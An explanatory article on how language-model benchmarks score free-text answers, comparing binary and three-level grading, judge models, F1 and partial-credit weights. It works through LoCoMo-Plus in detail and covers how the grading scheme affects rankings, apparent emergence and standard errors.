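# Three-level and binary grading of model answers: when partial credit helps and when it hides errors

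## How a benchmark turns an answer into a score

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. If the questions are multiple-choice, a program can check which letter the model picked. Many benchmarks ask for free-text answers, which can be partly right and partly wrong or incomplete, so someone has to decide how many points each one gets. Some benchmarks allow only two verdicts, correct and wrong. Others add a middle verdict, usually worth half a point.

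### The steps from question to average

Suppose a benchmark tests whether an assistant remembers earlier conversations. One question is "Which instrument did Tomas take up in March?" and the reference answer, the one recorded as correct, is "bass clarinet." The model under test might answer "A woodwind instrument." A judge, either a person or another language model, compares the response with the reference answer and gives it a label such as correct, partial or wrong. A fixed table converts the label into points. A program then averages the points across all questions to produce the score in the results table.

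Evaluation software usually records an answer's label separately from the points it earns. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has four standard labels. According to AISI's *Custom Scorers*, they convert by default to 1 for correct, 0.5 for partial, 0 for incorrect and 0 for no answer. A refusal and a false answer therefore have different labels in the log, but both count as 0 in the average. The conversion can also introduce errors. If a researcher creates a label such as "pass" and forgets to assign it a value, Inspect counts it as 0.

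AISI's *Model Grading* describes a default setup in which a judge model receives the question, the response, a criterion (often the reference answer) and instructions, and ends its output with C (correct) or I (incorrect). Partial credit is an optional setting. When the software cannot find a grade in the judge's output, it leaves that response out of the average, so the average covers fewer questions than the benchmark contains.

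### Why free text needs a judge

A judge model costs money and makes mistakes. For years, programs instead graded responses by comparing them with a reference answer, mostly using two measures, exact match and token F1. Exact match gives 1 if the two strings are identical, usually after cleaning up punctuation and capitals, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 counts shared words. If $P$ is the share of the response's words that appear in the reference and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response, then $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$.

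Suppose a model answers the question about Tomas with "In March Tomas took up bass clarinet." The answer contains both words of the reference, so $R = 1$, but it is seven words long, so $P = 2/7$ and $F_1$ is 0.44. The false answer "Bass guitar" shares one of its two words with the reference and gets 0.50.

Answer length has a large effect on F1 scores in real benchmarks. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives an example where the reference answer is "Sweden". The response "Sweden" gets an F1 of 1.00, and "The country is Sweden" gets 0.40. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, GPT-4o-mini's average F1 was 18.7, 36.1 and 52.9 percent under three different answering prompts. The paper attributes the whole 34-point difference to answer length. In *Locomo-Plus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence across several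 models. Exact match and F1 peaked when responses were about as long as the reference answers, roughly five tokens, and fell when responses were shorter or longer.

Word overlap can rank systems correctly but still distort the gaps between their scores. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) scored the same outputs with F1 and with GPT-5 as a judge. The order of the conditions was the same, but on answerable questions the gap between models that read the whole text and models that retrieved passages from it was wider under the judge. This was because F1 had given two of the models lower scores for adding explanations to yes-or-no answers.

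*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human labels for 1,288 answers from eight models on four reading-comprehension datasets. Exact match correlated with the human labels at 0.22 and F1 at 0.40. The best judge model, Qwen 2.5 72B, reached 0.85, and the weakest, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, reached 0.65. Two of the paper's authors did the labeling, with one person per question, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the gap between the judge models and the other two metrics is too wide for that to explain. Exact match gives no credit for "93.5%", for example, when the reference answer is "93.5".

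### Two labels, three labels, and how to collapse them

Binary grading labels each answer correct (1) or wrong (0). Three-level grading adds a partial label, usually worth 0.5. Partial credit means a score between zero and full marks for an answer that meets part of the requirement.

Graders can always convert three labels to two afterwards. A strict conversion counts partially correct answers as wrong, and a lenient one counts them as correct. The table shows how each scheme grades four responses about Tomas, along with each response's token F1 score.

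| Response | Token F1 | Three-level | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In March Tomas took up bass clarinet | 0.44 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A woodwind instrument | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Bass guitar | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Piano | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a share $c$ of the responses across a benchmark is correct and a share $p$ is partially correct, the strict score is $c$, the lenient score is $c + p$, and the three-level score is halfway between them at $c + p/2$. A model with six correct, two partially correct and two wrong answers out of ten scores 0.60 under strict grading, 0.80 under lenient grading and 0.70 under three-level grading.

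The terms "strict" and "lenient" come from TREC, a series of retrieval evaluations organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to TREC's *Question Answering Collections*, assessors in the 1999 question-answering track marked each answer correct or incorrect. A later label, "unsupported", was for a correct answer whose accompanying document didn't let a reader recognize it as correct. From 2000, TREC reported a strict score, which counted unsupported answers as wrong, and a lenient score, which counted them as correct. The middle label therefore marked a fault in the evidence rather than an incomplete answer.

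A more recent TREC track shows how much the treatment of partial support can change a score. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, graded long answers against a list of facts a good answer should contain, called nuggets, and marked some of them as vital. A judge labels each nugget as supported, partially supported or not supported by the answer. The answer's score is the mean of $s_i$ over the vital nuggets, where $s_i$ is 1, 0.5 or 0 for the three labels. The track's primary metric was a strict version that sets $s_i$ to 0 for partial support. In the paper's sample answer, on African rulers and the slave trade, the automatic judge found four of nine vital nuggets supported, three partially supported and two not supported. That answer scores $5.5/9 = 0.61$ with half points and $4/9 = 0.44$ under the strict rule. Counting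 partial support as full support would give $7/9 = 0.78$.

*SleuthBench* (2026), a benchmark built on signals hidden in data tables, still uses strict collapse. It labels answers correct, partial or incorrect, but its accuracy figure counts only the correct ones. Its makers preserve the graded files, so anyone can still find the partial answers. That is an advantage over giving the judge only two labels from the start. A judge with no partial label must mark "A woodwind instrument" either correct or incorrect, and nobody can tell from the output whether it would otherwise have been marked partial.

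### What a half point can mean

So far, a middle score has meant that the answer was partly right, but answers can be partly right in different ways. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* gives 0.5 to answers with some but not all of the required information. AISI says Inspect's optional partial credit is for answers "that are not entirely right but come close". "A woodwind instrument" is a coarse answer, true but less specific than the reference, while "alto clarinet" is a near miss, false but close. Inspect's wording could cover both, but it is much harder to say that a near miss contains "some of the required information". Some benchmarks, such as LoCoMo-Plus, avoid the problem by allowing the middle label only for certain kinds of question.

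A middle score can also mean that the model abstained (declined to answer), not that its answer was partly right. *RECON* (Arya, 2026), a benchmark of reasoning over long case files, scores single-choice questions +1 for a right choice, −0.2 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Each question has six options, so a blind guess earns $\frac{1}{6} - \frac{5}{6} \times 0.2 = 0$ on average, the same as abstaining. On the benchmark's free-text questions, abstaining also scores 0, but there 0 is the lowest score rather than the middle one.

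Those free-text questions produce another kind of middle score. Two judge models from different companies, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each grade every response as CORRECT or INCORRECT, with no partial label available. The score is the mean of the two verdicts: 1 if both accept the response, 0 if both reject it, and 0.5 if they disagree.

A score of 0.5 from averaging two judges' grades differs from partial credit. Arya's instructions require the judges to reject any response that omits a key fact, so "A woodwind instrument" gets 0 if both judges follow them, even if it is partly true. But a fully correct answer in unusual wording gets 0.5 if only one judge recognizes it as correct. Averaging is one way to handle a split. In Inspect's panels, a grade counts only if more than half of the judges give it, so two judges who disagree produce no grade.

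A single judge can also express doubt. *UQLM* (2025), a software package for estimating how far to trust a model's output, offers a judge template with the labels incorrect, uncertain and correct, scored as 0, 0.5 and 1. Reducing such a scale to two levels can badly distort the results. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) measures how well judge models agree with known ground truth about the tool calls of AI agents, and it lets them answer 0.5 when unsure. When the results were recomputed with every 0.5 counted as agreement, GPT-5.4, which had answered 0.5 in 28.2% of its verdicts, gained 11.9 percentage points. The new ranking of the judges had almost no correlation with the old one (0.03).

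RECON's headline number, the Score, mixes several of these meanings. It averages the single-choice marks, the two-judge means and the partial credit for questions with several right options or an order to reconstruct. Arya therefore also reports Accuracy, which allows no partial credit and no penalties. Among models that read the full case file, GPT-5.1 leads on Score, with 0.287 against 0.265 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Gemini leads on Accuracy, with 22.4% against 20.3%. Gemini also abstained far more often, on 37.6% of questions against 13.6%. The Score alone does not show how much of a model's result reflects what it knew and how much reflects its abstentions.

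### The number of labels and the line for "correct"

People arguing about binary grading often confuse how many labels the judge may use with how good an answer must be to count as correct.

Binary graders can differ in how strictly they define a correct answer. An example scorer in AISI's documentation accepts any number within 1% of the target, so a model that answers 125 when asked for 18 × 7 is marked correct, although an exact rule would require 126. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested stricter and looser rules on 141 answers that people had judged, 115 of them correct and 26 wrong. Exact match rejected 48 of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any response that contains a reference answer, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones. Token F1 also needs a cut-off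 to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Ho and colleagues tried several, and the correlation with human labels fell from 0.45 at a cut-off of 0.3 to 0.24 at 0.8.

SleuthBench uses three labels and accepts numbers within 5% of the reference. A number outside that range, given alone, is incorrect and doesn't earn a half point for being close. The same number given with the correct column name gets partial credit, because the column is a correct component of the answer.

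So the complaint that binary grading is too harsh may really be about where a benchmark draws the line between correct and incorrect. A benchmark that uses only two labels could still tell its judge to accept any true answer, and "A woodwind instrument" would then earn full marks. Ranking that answer above "Piano" and below "Bass clarinet" requires a third label.

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, describes this loss mathematically. The paper is about training, where a judge's verdicts serve as rewards for a model, but the argument also applies to grading. Cole treats each pass/fail verdict as a hidden score compared with one cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.5 and two answers score 0.6 and 0.7, doubling every score's distance from the cutoff stretches them to 0.7 and 0.9. Both answers still pass, so the verdicts don't change. A third grade adds a second cutoff, which is enough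 to detect the stretch under Cole's statistical assumptions. Cole constructed 14 such stretches from one judge's scores on mathematics and science problems, and all 14 were undetectable with two grades but detectable with three.

Cole recommends keeping at least three grades. The model supporting this recommendation fitted the mathematics and science data only approximately and failed on HealthBench, a third dataset. The result also assumes that the middle grade lies between the other two on a single scale. That is plausible for a coarse answer, less so for a near miss, and doubtful for an abstention or a split between judges. Before choosing between two and three labels, benchmark designers therefore have to decide which distinctions between answers the score should keep.

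## A benchmark that uses both schemes: LoCoMo-Plus

LoCoMo-Plus tests how well AI systems remember long conversations. It grades some types of question with two labels and others with three, so its results table contains scores from both schemes.

### Six types of question

LoCoMo-Plus extends an older benchmark, LoCoMo, described in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Language models played pairs of people with invented personalities and life events, and human annotators edited the resulting conversations for consistency. The conversations average 600 turns and 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), over as many as 32 sessions.

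*ATANT v1.1* (Tanguturi, 2026) counts 1,986 questions about the ten conversations in the public release. Of these, 446 are adversarial, meaning that the conversation contains no answer and the model should decline to give one. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) gives the sizes of the other four original types. In February 2026, Li and colleagues added a sixth type, called cognitive. According to *PreCoMem* (2026), it has 401 questions, 101 about causes and 100 each about states, goals and values.

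| Type | Questions | What a good answer needs | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 841 | One fact from one part of the conversation | Correct, partial, wrong |
| Multi-hop | 282 | Facts combined from several turns or sessions | Correct, partial, wrong |
| Commonsense | 96 | A speaker's traits or general knowledge | Correct, partial, wrong |
| Temporal | 321 | A date, a duration or an order of events | Correct, wrong |
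| Adversarial | 446 | Recognition that there is no answer | Correct, wrong |
| Cognitive | 401 | Use of something a speaker implied much earlier | Correct, wrong |

Unlike the other questions, the cognitive questions have no fact to look up. In one example from Li and colleagues, a user mentions preparing for an important exam and wanting few distractions. Much later, the user asks whether to start a new TV series that everyone is talking about. Many replies would be reasonable from someone who had never heard about the exam, but a good reply takes it into account.

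For these questions, language models wrote short dialogues that each contain a cue, such as the exam, and then wrote later remarks that depend on the cue. People threw out cues that weren't worth remembering. Software then removed pairs in which the cue and the remark had similar wording, since a search program could have matched them, and people checked that the remaining pairs really required the cue. Li and colleagues inserted the surviving pairs into LoCoMo conversations. The model under test gets every question as an ordinary next turn in the conversation, with no hint about its type, and only the judge's instructions differ by type.

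### Why only some types have a partial label

Li and colleagues keep the partial label for factual and commonsense questions because answers can be true but too general, like "seafood" when the reference is "grilled salmon", and they want to separate these from invented answers. They count a near miss on a temporal question as wrong, and they instruct the judge that "Precision is key, no partial credit." They also leave out the partial label for adversarial questions, where the model either declines or makes something up, and for cognitive questions, where they argue it either shows awareness of the cue or doesn't.

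The judge's instructions don't quite match this reasoning. They define partial as "minor inaccuracies or incomplete reasoning", which fits a near miss better than a coarse answer. "Seafood" contains no inaccuracy, and the dinner question requires no reasoning. The instructions also define wrong as "factually incorrect", which covers minor inaccuracies too. The boundary between partial and wrong is therefore unclear, and a judge may give half marks to false answers, although the stated purpose of partial credit was to reward true ones.

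Cognitive questions have a similar mismatch. Li and colleagues formally define a correct response as any response consistent with the constraint implied by the earlier dialogue. The judge, however, must mark a response correct if it "explicitly acknowledges or adapts to" the cue. A reply that mentions the exam and then recommends watching the whole series tonight would pass the judge's rule but fail the formal definition. Two labels are enough only if acknowledging a constraint and respecting it always occur together.

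Tanguturi found that 444 of the 446 adversarial questions have an empty reference answer. A judge can't grade these by comparison with a reference, so it needs a separate rule that counts declining as correct.

Li and colleagues do not state how many points a partial label earns, and the judge returns only a label and a reason. The published scores suggest it earns half a point. GPT-5-nano's 54.08% on the 282 multi-hop questions corresponds to 152.5 questions, and Qwen2.5-3B's 48.44% on the 96 commonsense questions corresponds to 46.5. Eleven of the tested models read the whole conversation without a memory system, and all of their multi-hop and commonsense scores correspond to a whole or half number of questions. Their temporal scores, where the judge can't use the partial label, all correspond to whole numbers. The single-hop scores fit this pattern less well (75.00% of 841 is 630.75),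 perhaps because a few answers were left out of the count, but half a point is by far the most likely value.

### How well the judge agreed with people

Li and colleagues compared labels from two people and from their judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agreement score was 0.903 between the two people, and 0.801 and 0.820 between the judge and each person.

LoCoMo-Plus also reports scores from a second judge, GPT-4o, for the same responses from six Qwen models. The scores changed by 0.68 to 3.33 points, and the models' ranking stayed the same. GPT-4o gave higher scores to five of the six, and the two weakest models gained the most. These are net changes, so they can hide larger disagreements about individual answers. If GPT-4o raises one answer from partial to correct and lowers another from partial to wrong, the model's score stays the same.

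A related weakness is that each agreement figure covers all the compared answers, with no breakdown by question type or label. About half of the benchmark's questions (1,219 of 2,387) allow a partial label. Suppose that the compared answers had the same mix, that the scores are plain percentages of matching labels, and that the judge matched a person on 90% of the answers with two possible labels. If overall agreement were 80%, the judge would have matched on only about 70% of the answers with three possible labels. Even that 70% would be weak evidence that the judge applies the partial label well if people rarely used it, because a judge that never used the label would lose agreement only on the answers people marked partial.

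*A-TMA* (2026), a paper on memory in AI agents, reports the kind of breakdown missing here. One person relabeled 100 answers, half of them from LoCoMo, without seeing the labels from the judge, Llama 3.3 70B. The annotator and the judge both used three labels, and they agreed on 80 answers. Counting partial as correct raised agreement to 93, so 13 of the 20 disagreements were about whether an answer was partial or fully correct. On the LoCoMo half, three-label agreement was lower, at 72%. Many of the remaining disagreements concerned relative dates, where this rubric did allow partial credit, and answers that named the right thing but left out a required detail. With one annotator and 100 answers, the percentages are rough, and Llama may be a worse judge than Gemini. Still, the overall 80% is about the same as the figure for LoCoMo-Plus, and most of the disagreement behind it involved the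 partial label.

### Did the validation cover the original questions?

The LoCoMo-Plus paper's comparison of the two judges covered the original LoCoMo questions and apparently left out the cognitive ones. In that comparison, Gemini's scores for the six Qwen models match their averages on the original questions, apart from a difference of 0.03 points for one model. The same models score far lower on the cognitive questions, between 9.57 and 19.24. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) claims the opposite, that the new judging method "was only validated on the new cognitive questions", leaving the five original types unchecked.

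The comparison with human labels included at least one original question, since Li and colleagues discuss one as an example of disagreement. They don't say how many others it included.

Penfield Labs' criticism of the reference answers is better supported. LoCoMo-Plus reuses the original answers, and the audit found errors in 6.4% of those it checked. *LazyMem* (2026) reports a similar rate, with faulty references for 19 questions in an evaluation that used 314. Penfield Labs also point out that the judge defaults to GPT-4o-mini. Neither of the validation tests used that model, so they don't show how reliable the scores are with the default settings.

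### The charity race

The example of disagreement involves one of these faulty references. In a conversation dated Thursday, May 25, 2023, Melanie tells Caroline that she ran a charity race "last Saturday". The question is when she ran it. The reference answer is "The Sunday before 25 May 2023", and the model under test answered the Saturday before May 25. Both human graders marked the model's answer wrong. The judge marked it correct on the grounds that the reference conflicted with the dialogue.

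The judge was right about the date, and Li and colleagues present the case as evidence of its reliability. The case also shows why agreement with people is an imperfect measure of accuracy. Both people made the same mistake because they trusted the same reference, which raised their agreement with each other and lowered the judge's agreement with them. Cases like this may explain part of the gap between 0.903 and the judge's figures, but Li and colleagues give one example and no count, so how much is unknown.

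It's also unclear how the judge had access to the fact that Melanie said Saturday. The published instructions for temporal questions like this one include only the question, the reference answer and the response, while those for other question types also include the relevant passage of dialogue. Because the temporal instructions require the time to match exactly, a judge using them would have marked the answer wrong. Either the judge had different instructions in this case or the published version is incomplete. Anyone who copies the published version can expect their judge to follow the faulty reference.

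A partial label wouldn't have helped much. A judge comparing Saturday with Sunday might have marked the model's correct answer as partly correct and given it half a point. The error in the reference would then have looked like a small error by the model.

### Scores by question type

The table gives results from Li and colleagues for four models that read the whole conversation and for A-Mem, a memory system that uses GPT-4o to answer. The number in brackets is how many labels the judge could choose from. The average covers the five original question types, weighted by number of questions.

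| System | Single-hop (3) | Multi-hop (3) | Commonsense (3) | Temporal (2) | Adversarial (2) | Average | Cognitive (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 75.00 | 54.08 | 73.96 | 50.16 | 17.53 | 54.96 | 14.84 |
| GPT-4o | 78.13 | 52.30 | 69.79 | 45.79 | 48.99 | 62.99 | 21.05 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.33 | 48.23 | 57.29 | 38.94 | 68.09 | 63.45 | 19.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.83 | 52.48 | 63.54 | 73.83 | 73.03 | 71.78 | 26.06 |
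| A-Mem | 76.90 | 55.60 | 68.10 | 49.30 | 35.20 | 59.64 | 17.20 |

GPT-5-nano scored 75.00 on single-hop questions and 17.53 on adversarial ones. Some of that difference could come from the grading, because only the first score can include half points. If partial answers earn 0.5, a score of 75.00 could mean anything from 75% correct and none partial to 50% correct and 50% partial, so strict grading would put the score between 50 and 75. Even 50 is far above 17.53, so GPT-5-nano was much worse at declining to answer than at recalling facts.

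Smaller differences are harder to interpret. GPT-5-nano's multi-hop score is about four points above its temporal score. If more than 8% of its multi-hop answers were partial, strict grading would reverse that order. The results table doesn't include label counts, so readers can't check how many were partial.

The average combines these columns as if a point meant the same thing in each. It also depends heavily on how many questions of each type the benchmark happens to contain. GPT-4o beats Qwen2.5-14B on four of the five original types but has a lower average, because Qwen did much better on the adversarial questions. (The averages for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 appear to be swapped in the paper. Calculated from the columns, GPT-4o's is about 62.3, which leaves it behind Qwen either way.)

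Many researchers leave out the adversarial questions. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so in *T-Mem* when they reused these results, and the order of two systems changed even though their answers were the same. GPT-4o reading the full conversation is ahead of A-Mem when all five question types are counted, but A-Mem leads by 66.70 to 66.14 when the adversarial questions are left out.

Li and colleagues measure how hard their new cognitive questions are by subtracting each system's cognitive score from its LoCoMo average. For GPT-5-nano the gap is 40.12 points. Here too, only the LoCoMo average includes half points. Given GPT-5-nano's scores, half points could account for at most about 18 points of the gap, which leaves at least 21. The cognitive questions were therefore harder for it on average than the original ones, although its adversarial score was almost as low as its cognitive score.

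Newer memory systems have done much better on the cognitive questions. The best score in the original paper was 26.06, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Guo and colleagues, some of whom also worked on LoCoMo-Plus, reported 74.81 for their system in June 2026, and *JustMem* (2026) reported 62.59 for another system in September.

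## What partial credit does to averages and rankings

A partial label usually earns half a point, but a benchmark can give it any weight $w$ from 0 to 1. With $c$ and $p$ as the shares of correct and partial answers, a system's score is

$$s = c + w\,p$$

A partial answer earns credit $w$, which is 0 under strict collapse, 1 under lenient collapse, and 0.5 under half credit. Half credit counts two partial answers the same as one correct answer and one wrong one, and this choice can change which system ranks first.

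### When the weight changes the ranking

Suppose two systems answer the same 100 questions. System A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. System B gets 40 right, 40 partially right and 20 wrong.

| System | Correct | Partial | Wrong | Strict score | Half-credit score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |

A leads by 20 points under strict collapse, B leads by 20 under lenient collapse, and they tie at half credit. Setting $c_A + w\,p_A$ equal to $c_B + w\,p_B$ and solving for $w$ gives the weight at which any two systems tie:

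$$w^* = \frac{c_A - c_B}{p_B - p_A}$$

Here that is $(0.60 - 0.40)/(0.40 - 0) = 0.5$. A leads at any lower weight and B at any higher one.

Many pairs of systems stay in the same order whatever weight between 0 and 1 a partially correct answer gets. Strict collapse ranks systems by how many answers they get right, and lenient collapse ranks them by how few they get wrong. A system that does better on both counts leads at every weight. The weight can change the order only when one system gets more answers right and the other gets fewer wrong, which can happen if one commits to specific answers and the other gives vague ones when unsure.

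The tied averages of 60 don't show that difference. Someone who will act on the answers without checking them might prefer B, which gives half as many wrong answers, while someone filling in a database might prefer A, because a vague entry is no use to them. Neither can choose from the average alone, but with the three counts each could apply a weight that fits their purpose. Publishing the counts takes a few extra columns in a results table.

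### Answers with several parts

Binary grading can hide even more when an answer has several parts. Suppose a question asks for five facts and a system gets each one right with probability $q$, independently of the others. If the answer earns a point only when all five are right, the average score is $q^5$. A system with $q = 0.8$ scores 0.33 and one with $q = 0.9$ scores 0.59, although marking each fact separately would give them 0.80 and 0.90. The all-or-nothing scores correctly describe how often each system gives a complete answer, but a reader could easily mistake 0.33 for the share of facts the weaker system gets right.

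The next table adds half credit, assuming that the judge gives a partial label to any answer with one to four correct facts.

| Chance of getting each fact right | All five required | Half credit | Marked fact by fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

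Half credit is closer to the fact-by-fact score but still distorts it, because an answer with four correct facts earns the same half point as an answer with one. Lenient collapse, which counts partly correct answers as correct, can't distinguish the systems at 0.8 and 0.9. Nearly every answer contains at least one correct fact, so both would score 1.00 after rounding.

Requiring every part can still be the right rule. *TRUEBench* (2025), a benchmark for workplace assistants, gives each task a list of criteria and passes a response only if it meets all of them. The paper also tested two kinds of partial credit, one based on the share of criteria met and the other on the share of conversation turns that met every criterion. The pass/fail ranking of models agreed more closely with the rankings from three other benchmarks than either partial-credit ranking did. The paper takes this as support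 for strictness, since one broken requirement can spoil a response, as when a summary is the right length but in the wrong language. But agreement with other benchmarks is indirect evidence, because it doesn't show which ranking better matches what users need.

### Steady progress that looks sudden

In the table above, accuracy per fact rises by 10 percentage points with each row. The all-or-nothing score rises by 5 points at first, then by 9, 16, 26 and 41. Someone who saw only that column might think the systems had suddenly learned to do the task.

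*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined emergent abilities as those that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and so can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) argued that the sudden jumps in performance came mostly from the choice of metric. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $q$, and the answer has $L$ tokens, its exact-match accuracy is roughly $q^L$. As $q$ grows smoothly, accuracy stays near zero and then rises quickly, and the rise is sharper for longer answers.

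In tests of the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, accuracy on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump in the larger models. Scoring the same outputs by edit distance, which counts how many tokens would have to change to match the correct answer, showed gradual improvement instead. With more test questions, even the small models were right more often than chance. Small tests can easily miss this, because a model that is right 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of scoring zero on 50 questions.

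In published results for other models on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade of 1 or 0. For LaMDA, a Google model family whose outputs were available, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities were from the right answer.

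Later experiments found jumps that a finer metric didn't remove. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared them by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy stayed at the guessing level of 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. The probability the models gave to the correct option followed the same pattern, although that measure has no cutoff. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better performance on the task.

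*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that the performance of models trained to add numbers clustered around two levels. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous error score.

All-or-nothing scoring can create an apparent jump, but it doesn't explain every jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score where possible before claiming that an ability is emergent. If a benchmark stores only correct and wrong labels, someone has to grade the answers again to make that check. A partial label helps somewhat, but in the five-fact example the half-credit score still rises slowly and then quickly, by 3 points in the first step and 20 in the last.

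### How much noise each scheme leaves

A benchmark score is an average over a limited number of questions, so it would change somewhat with a different set. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, the square root of the variance of a single question's score divided by the number of questions. Under three-level grading, a question's score is 1 with probability $c$, $w$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Its variance is $c + w^2p - s^2$, which at half credit becomes

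$$c + \frac{p}{4} - s^2$$

The variance of the per-question scores is $0.60 - 0.36 = 0.24$ for system A and $0.40 + 0.10 - 0.36 = 0.14$ for system B. With 100 questions, the standard errors are 4.9 and 3.7 percentage points. B's standard error is smaller because 40 of its answers earn 0.5, close to its average of 0.60.

Researchers often calculate the variance with a shortcut, $s(1-s)$, which is correct only when every score is 0 or 1. When partial answers get half credit, the shortcut overstates the variance by exactly $p/4$, so B would appear to have a standard error of 4.9 instead of 3.7. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that Meta's Llama 3 technical report had used the shortcut even for fractional scores such as F1. Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, uses the general formula.

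Half credit can shrink the gap between systems along with the standard error, so a smaller standard error doesn't mean it tells them apart better. In the five-fact example with 100 questions, the systems at 0.8 and 0.9 are 26 points apart under all-or-nothing grading, and the standard error of that difference is 6.8. Under half credit, the gap is 13 points and the standard error is 3.4. The gap is 3.9 standard errors in both cases because almost no answer gets all five facts wrong, so the judge in effect uses only two labels, worth 0.5 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Marking each fact separately tells the systems apart better, with a gap of 10 points and a standard error of 2.2, or 4.5 standard errors. All-or-nothing grading would need about 134 questions to separate them as clearly.

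Standard errors also don't include uncertainty about the weight given to partial credit. A leads B by 20 points under strict collapse, with a standard error of 6.9, but B leads A by 20 points under lenient collapse, with a standard error of 6.3. Both differences are statistically significant by the usual test, and adding more questions would only make each result look more certain.

These figures are calculated as if the two systems' scores were independent. When systems answer the same questions, Miller recommends subtracting their scores question by question and calculating the standard error from the differences. The same questions tend to be hard for different systems, so some of the noise cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between A's and B's half-credit scores, the standard error of the difference would fall from 6.2 to 4.4 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025)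 also recommends paired comparison, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two models. These comparisons require each system's label for every question, so publishing the three totals isn't enough.

### What a scale loses when it is cut in two

Psychologists had measured the losses from two-way grading long before language models. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, showed that when two correlated variables are normally distributed, cutting one of them into "high" and "low" at the mean reduces the correlation to about 80% of its original value. In Cohen's examples, the cut reduces statistical power as much as throwing away 38% of the cases. A study that needed 84 people to detect a correlation of 0.30 would need 133 after the cut.

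Splitting scores into high and low loses more information when the cutoff is further from the middle. If the cutoff is one standard deviation above the mean, so that only 16% of cases count as high, the loss is equivalent to discarding 55% of all cases. This suggests that a strict grading rule on a benchmark loses the most information on hard questions, where few answers pass.

Cohen's figures depend on having a continuous scale to cut. The quality of a long explanation may vary continuously, but a phone number with one wrong digit is no more useful than one with five. Cohen also assumes the finer measurements already exist, whereas a benchmark's judge has to produce them. If the judge assigns the partial label inconsistently, some of the extra information will be noise.

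A third category recovers part of the efficiency lost in a two-way split. *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third* (Gelman and Park, 2008) compares the top and bottom groups of a normally distributed variable and leaves out the middle. This retains 81% of the efficiency of a full regression, against 63% for a two-way split, which is about half of the loss recovered. In *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variable is a bad idea* (Gelman, 2015), the psychologist McClelland objects that these efficiencies hold only when the two variables are uncorrelated. His objection matters less when comparing two systems of nearly equal quality, because the relationship between system and score is then weak.

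The size of the middle group matters more. The 81% figure applies when 27% of cases are at each end and 46% are in the middle. In *SleuthBench*, the judge marked only about 6% of answers as partial, so the third label can't add nearly as much there.

### Estimating what a partial answer is worth

Educational testing has a way to avoid assuming that a partial answer lies exactly halfway between wrong and correct. Masters (1982), in *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring*, proposed a statistical model for questions with two or more ordered labels, in which the number of labels and the spacing between them can differ from question to question. For a question with three labels, the model is

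$$\ln\frac{P(\text{partial})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \theta + \beta_1, \qquad \ln\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{partial})} = \theta + \beta_2$$

where $\theta$ is the ability of the person or system taking the test, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ belong to the question. The data determine all three. On one question, almost any system might manage a partial answer, while on another even a partial answer might be a sign of high ability.

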